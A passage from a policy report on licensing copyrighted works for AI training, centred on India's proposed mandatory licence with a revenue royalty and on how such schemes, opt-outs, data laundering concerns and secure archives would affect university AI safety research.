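The flat fee is trivial for the large developer but takes a quarter of the university's budget. A price per token would take half the budget, even though the university uses far less text than the developer. Only the fees tied to spending or revenue leave the project mostly intact. Peukert expects large firms to bear most of the cost of a statutory licence because they need more data and gain more from it. How much this would help a university depends on whether the fee is based on the amount of text used or the money made from it.

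Under a fee on revenue, creators would get nothing from a model that a company uses only inside its own business, unless the law assigns some of the company's income to the model. A company can use a valuable model this way for years.

### India's mandatory licence

India's proposal is the most detailed government plan for such a system. A committee formed by DPIIT recommended a mandatory blanket licence covering every copyrighted work that a developer can lawfully access. Owners could not refuse to license their work. Developers could not use the licence to get around a paywall or digital lock, but once they had paid for access, they could train without asking permission.

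A developer would pay nothing during training. After putting a system on the market, it would pay a percentage of that system's gross worldwide revenue, excluding taxes, every year. A government committee would set the percentage and review it every three years, and anyone affected could challenge it in court. DPIIT does not suggest a percentage for AI, but it cites a case in which Indian radio stations had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue.

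Developers that have already trained on copyrighted works and are earning money from the results would also have to pay. This would reduce existing companies' head start over new ones.

A new nonprofit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money and divide it among organisations for each class of work, such as literature or music. These organisations would pay owners who had registered their works, including non-members. An organisation could pay the same amount for every work, or more for works with many readers, citations or awards.

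Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) describes the main change as a shift from permission for training to payment on deployment. This makes the plan attractive for research. The university in the example would owe nothing because it has no sales to which the 2% rate would apply. DPIIT sets no special terms for universities, but a lab that sells nothing doesn't need them. Such a lab might have to submit a short form describing its training data.

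The charge applies to revenue, not profit, so it could affect researchers who sell services. Suppose a for-profit evaluator trains a model to detect dangerous requests and earns $500,000 a year from it. At a rate of 2%, the evaluator would owe $10,000 even if it made a loss. India's IT ministry wanted to exempt anyone below a minimum revenue. Most of the committee thought this unnecessary because a small company would owe little. A threshold would still spare small evaluators the work of calculating and reporting what they owe.

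Several groups oppose the proposal. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, dissented within the committee and asked for a right to text and data mining (TDM) that owners could opt out of. CCIA (2026), an American technology trade association, objects that a charge on worldwide revenue, regardless of how much a company uses Indian works, amounts to a tax on US companies. Takshashila Institution's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026) argues that a single official body cannot find the right price and that the money may not reach creators. It cites as a warning an Indian labour welfare fund that collected 5,200 crore (52 billion) rupees without paying them out.

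None of this is law yet. The government expected to propose amending the Copyright Act after a second working paper, on whether AI-generated works can have copyright. In December 2025 an official promised that paper in about two months (Deccan Chronicle, *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights*). By early October 2026 the committee had still not prepared it (Hindustan Times, *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months*, 2026).

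The courts may settle the matter before the government does. In its provisional ruling for OpenAI, the Delhi High Court held that language models would become economically unviable if developers needed licences from many sources, according to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. That argument counts strongly against negotiated opt-in but only weakly against DPIIT's plan, under which a developer needs only one licence. But if the final judgment treats training as fair dealing, developers will have no reason to pay unless Parliament changes the law.

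### When a company uses the university's model

The university is less certain to owe nothing once it publishes its model. Suppose a company downloads the weights, builds a tutoring service on them and earns $20 million a year. A 2% fee would come to $400,000 a year, and either the company or the university would have to pay it.

DPIIT proposes that if a developer sells or transfers its system or training data without commercialising it, whoever acquires it must pay from then on. A developer that licenses the system or data to others would have to ensure that either it or its licensees pay, and put this in the licence agreement.

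A free download does not clearly fall under either rule. It resembles a transfer because the university has given something away, but it also resembles licensing because developers usually release weights under a public licence. If the licensing rule applies, the university would have to make sure that a company it has never dealt with pays royalties. If the company did not pay, the university might face a claim for $400,000, which is 40% of the project's budget. The same problem would arise if the company trained its own model on the university's published dataset.

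Legislators could solve this by making whoever earns the revenue solely responsible for the royalty. Without such a rule, a cautious university might keep its weights private or forbid commercial use. A ban on commercial use would shut out for-profit evaluators, and the model would no longer meet the usual definition of open.

DPIIT suggests reducing the royalty in proportion to the share of training data that is proprietary, such as data the developer owns or has obtained under an agreement. It is unclear whether text under a public licence like CC BY would count. If it did not, a company that built its service on a Comma model might owe as much as one whose model was trained on news articles, even though rights holders had already allowed free use of Comma's training text. Companies would then have less reason to support collections like the Common Pile, which researchers also use. Exempting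 openly licensed text would avoid this.

### Can one licence cover every kind of work?

Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar whose objection DPIIT discusses, doubts that collective licensing can work for AI. Earlier schemes each served one industry, such as radio stations that needed music. AI developers use text, images, video and music, often in the same model, and some kinds of work are worth much more to them than others. Licensing each kind separately would bring back many of the negotiations that collective licensing is meant to avoid, while a single licence would need a price that suited every kind.

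The objection is weaker for the experiments that small safety labs run. A lab that trains only on text might need licences from a few bodies for books, journals and news. But no such body covers most web pages and forum posts.

DPIIT's system charges developers a flat percentage of revenue and divides the money by broad classes of work, so nobody has to calculate what one poem contributed to a model. This keeps the bill simple for developers, but creators' payments may have little to do with how useful their work was. CCIA also objects that if each registered work earns the same amount, people have a reason to register as many as they can. AI makes this easier because it can produce works in bulk. DPIIT wants the organisations that pay creators to check for fake and duplicate claims.

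These problems affect creators far more than researchers. Sag's criticism that collective licensing for language models would work like a tax applies here too, but to train a model, a university needs permission to use the whole collection at a price it can afford, not an accurate division of royalties.

A levy could also avoid individual payments. Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons* argues that nobody can reliably trace most of the information in AI systems to particular creators, so the money should support institutions that produce public information, such as open-access publishers, public broadcasters, Wikipedia and public AI infrastructure. Open Future likewise objects that India's plan would pay only copyright owners. A 1% levy on a company with $10 billion in revenue would raise $100 million a year, enough for a hundred projects like the university's. But novelists and photographers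 whose work trained the model might receive none of it.

### Could payment leave creators with fewer customers?

Paying creators for training data does not necessarily protect their existing sales. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells creators' work and also offers an AI trained on it, much as some stock photography sites do. The model has two creators, one of higher quality than the other. Customers either buy from one of them or use the AI to make something that fits their taste exactly. The platform sets both prices, and a creator who leaves takes her training data with her.

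In the model, a creator stays only if her income covers her costs:

income without compensation = share × sales of her own work

income with compensation = share × (sales of her own work + her part of AI revenue)

Suppose a photographer needs $500 a month to stay on a platform. Without compensation for AI use, she has to earn all of it by selling photographs, so the platform keeps prices low enough for people to buy them. With compensation, she might earn $600 from AI revenue alone. The platform can then raise prices until nobody buys her photographs, and she will still stay to supply data.

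Luo and colleagues find that the AI's quality and price are the same in both cases, so the extra displacement comes entirely from the higher price of creators' work. Compensation raises both creators' earnings and total welfare but leaves customers worse off. The effect can disappear if customers have to put enough effort into getting a good result from the AI.

This is a serious warning for platforms that sell creators' work and train on it. It applies much less to a general licence for language models, because a developer that trains on novels does not set their price, so it cannot raise it to push readers towards its chatbot. The model also does not cover a university that sells nothing. A government that wants creators to keep selling their work as well as earn an income would need other policies besides a levy.

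### Losing the right to refuse

Under India's plan, a poet who objects to AI on principle could not keep published poems out of training. The poet would receive a royalty but lose a choice that copyright normally protects. Peukert's statutory licence would have the same effect unless it included an opt-out.

DPIIT argues that a right to refuse mostly benefits large owners, because small creators may not know how to opt out and cannot check whether developers comply. It also warns that missing works could make models biased or less capable. The experiment by Fan and colleagues only weakly supports this warning. Respecting opt-outs barely reduced their small model's overall performance, although a complete right to refuse could reduce it more.

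A law could keep safety research open by letting owners refuse commercial training but not non-commercial research, much as the EU's research exception overrides opt-outs. The poet could then keep the poems out of commercial chatbots, while a university could still use them to study memorisation. Refusals would still affect researchers who depend on companies for strong open-weight models, because those companies would have less text to train on.

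Owners would also keep some practical control under India's plan, since developers need lawful access. A publisher could put its articles behind a paywall. If many did this, the university would still owe no royalty but might spend much of its budget on subscriptions.

### Could companies launder data through universities?

Under a research exception, a company could fund a university to assemble a dataset that the company could not lawfully build itself, then train a commercial model on it. DPIIT cites a study for the European Parliament that calls this data laundering and warns that the practice could defeat the limits of the EU's research exception.

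The concern is reasonable even if nobody intends to cheat. LAION gave its image dataset away, and companies trained commercial models on it. A rule based only on why someone first collected the data would not account for later uses.

Legislators could respond by restricting what researchers may share, as UK law does. This makes laundering harder but also stops honest replication. Legislators could instead require researchers to release datasets and models only for non-commercial use. A university could not easily enforce that condition on outside users, and for-profit evaluators would lose access.

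A levy on revenue deals with the problem by charging the company that earns money from the model. Suppose a company gives the university $1 million to train a model, takes the weights and earns $50 million a year from them. At 2%, it would owe $1 million a year, the same as if it had trained the model itself. The company would save nothing on royalties by going through the university, so lawmakers would have less reason to limit what the university shares.

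Some laundering would still be profitable under a levy. A company could use the model internally and report no revenue from it. It could also hide the model's origin, so the body collecting the levy would need the power to inspect the company's records. Owners who want to refuse commercial training altogether would gain little from a levy, since it would pay them for uses they never wanted, so limits on sharing would still matter to them.

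### Letting researchers in without letting data out

Lawmakers who do not want to allow open sharing could let researchers work on protected text inside a computer system that the text cannot leave. HathiTrust, the library group that won the 2014 fair use case, already does this with scanned books. Its research centre gives scholars a secure virtual computer where they can analyse the text but cannot freely export it, and staff review results before releasing them.

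Unlike the live web, a secure archive can keep a fixed version of its texts, so two approved teams can run an experiment on the same documents. In the example of the 5,000 documents that seemed to cause dangerous advice, the second lab would apply for access, remove the same documents and train again, without having to collect any texts itself.

The archive would need suitable chips for this. Twenty versions of the two-day experiment with 10 billion tokens would take 40 days on one chip and cost about $4,800 at $5 an hour. A public archive could plausibly offer that. An experiment as large as the one by O'Brien and colleagues would require something closer to a national computing centre.

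| Safety work | Possible if the data cannot leave? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for leaked test questions | Yes | Someone must supply the data to the archive |
| Matching a model's answer to its training text | Yes | Researchers can publish only short extracts |
| Training small models with and without certain documents | Yes | The archive must provide chips |
| Examining the activations of those models | Yes, inside | Other teams need access to repeat the work |
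| Releasing the weights | Sometimes | The weights may contain memorised works |
| Publishing the full training set | No | This is what the restrictions prevent |
| Letting anyone repeat the experiment | No | The operator decides who may enter |

Releasing weights is the hardest case because staff cannot find memorised text by reading them, whereas they can inspect a table of word counts in a few minutes. At the estimated limit of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could memorise up to 450 megabytes, roughly as much text as a thousand novels. Reviewers would have to run automated tests using passages from the archive, and the model could still contain memorised text even if the tests found none.

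Researchers also cannot use an archive to study what a commercial model learned unless the archive holds that model's training data. A developer could put its data in such an environment for auditors or academics, but its data licences might forbid this. Legislators could make access for safety research a standard term of any statutory licence, so that developers would not have to ask each supplier for permission.

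### Markets and public data banks

Several governments want to make data easier to obtain, but their plans serve different purposes. On 31 October 2026, India's IT ministry launched the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture for AI Training, a handbook for sharing AI training data while protecting privacy (Hindustan Times, *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*, 2026). Such a framework could help a hospital share records for a study of how models memorise personal details, but it would not replace a copyright licence.

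The UK government's planned Creative Content Exchange is meant to be a marketplace for digitised cultural and creative works. It could let the university look for text in one place and sign standard contracts. But the university would still face many of the same obstacles as in existing markets unless sellers offered research prices and allowed replication.

A public data bank would go further by obtaining the rights once for many researchers. Suppose 50 university labs each need contracts with the same three publishers. At $100,000 of legal and technical work per contract, they would spend $15 million before paying for any text. A data bank that signed three contracts would spend $300,000. It would still have to pay the publishers, who would probably charge more for 50 users than for one. But it could bargain for the terms that research needs, including fixed versions of the data, access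 for people checking results, and permission to release model weights that pass a memorisation test. Public money or a levy on commercial developers could cover the fees.

The bank's operator would also gain power over researchers. If only universities could apply, independent nonprofits and unaffiliated individuals would be shut out again, even though the text was already paid for. If a government or a group of AI companies controlled admission, it could delay a study whose findings it feared. Platforms' approval of researchers has sometimes been slow and unclear. A data bank could reduce this risk by publishing its criteria, setting deadlines for decisions and letting rejected applicants appeal to an independent body. It could also judge applicants by their project and security instead of their employer, so an individual with a sound plan could work on the same documents as a university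 lab.
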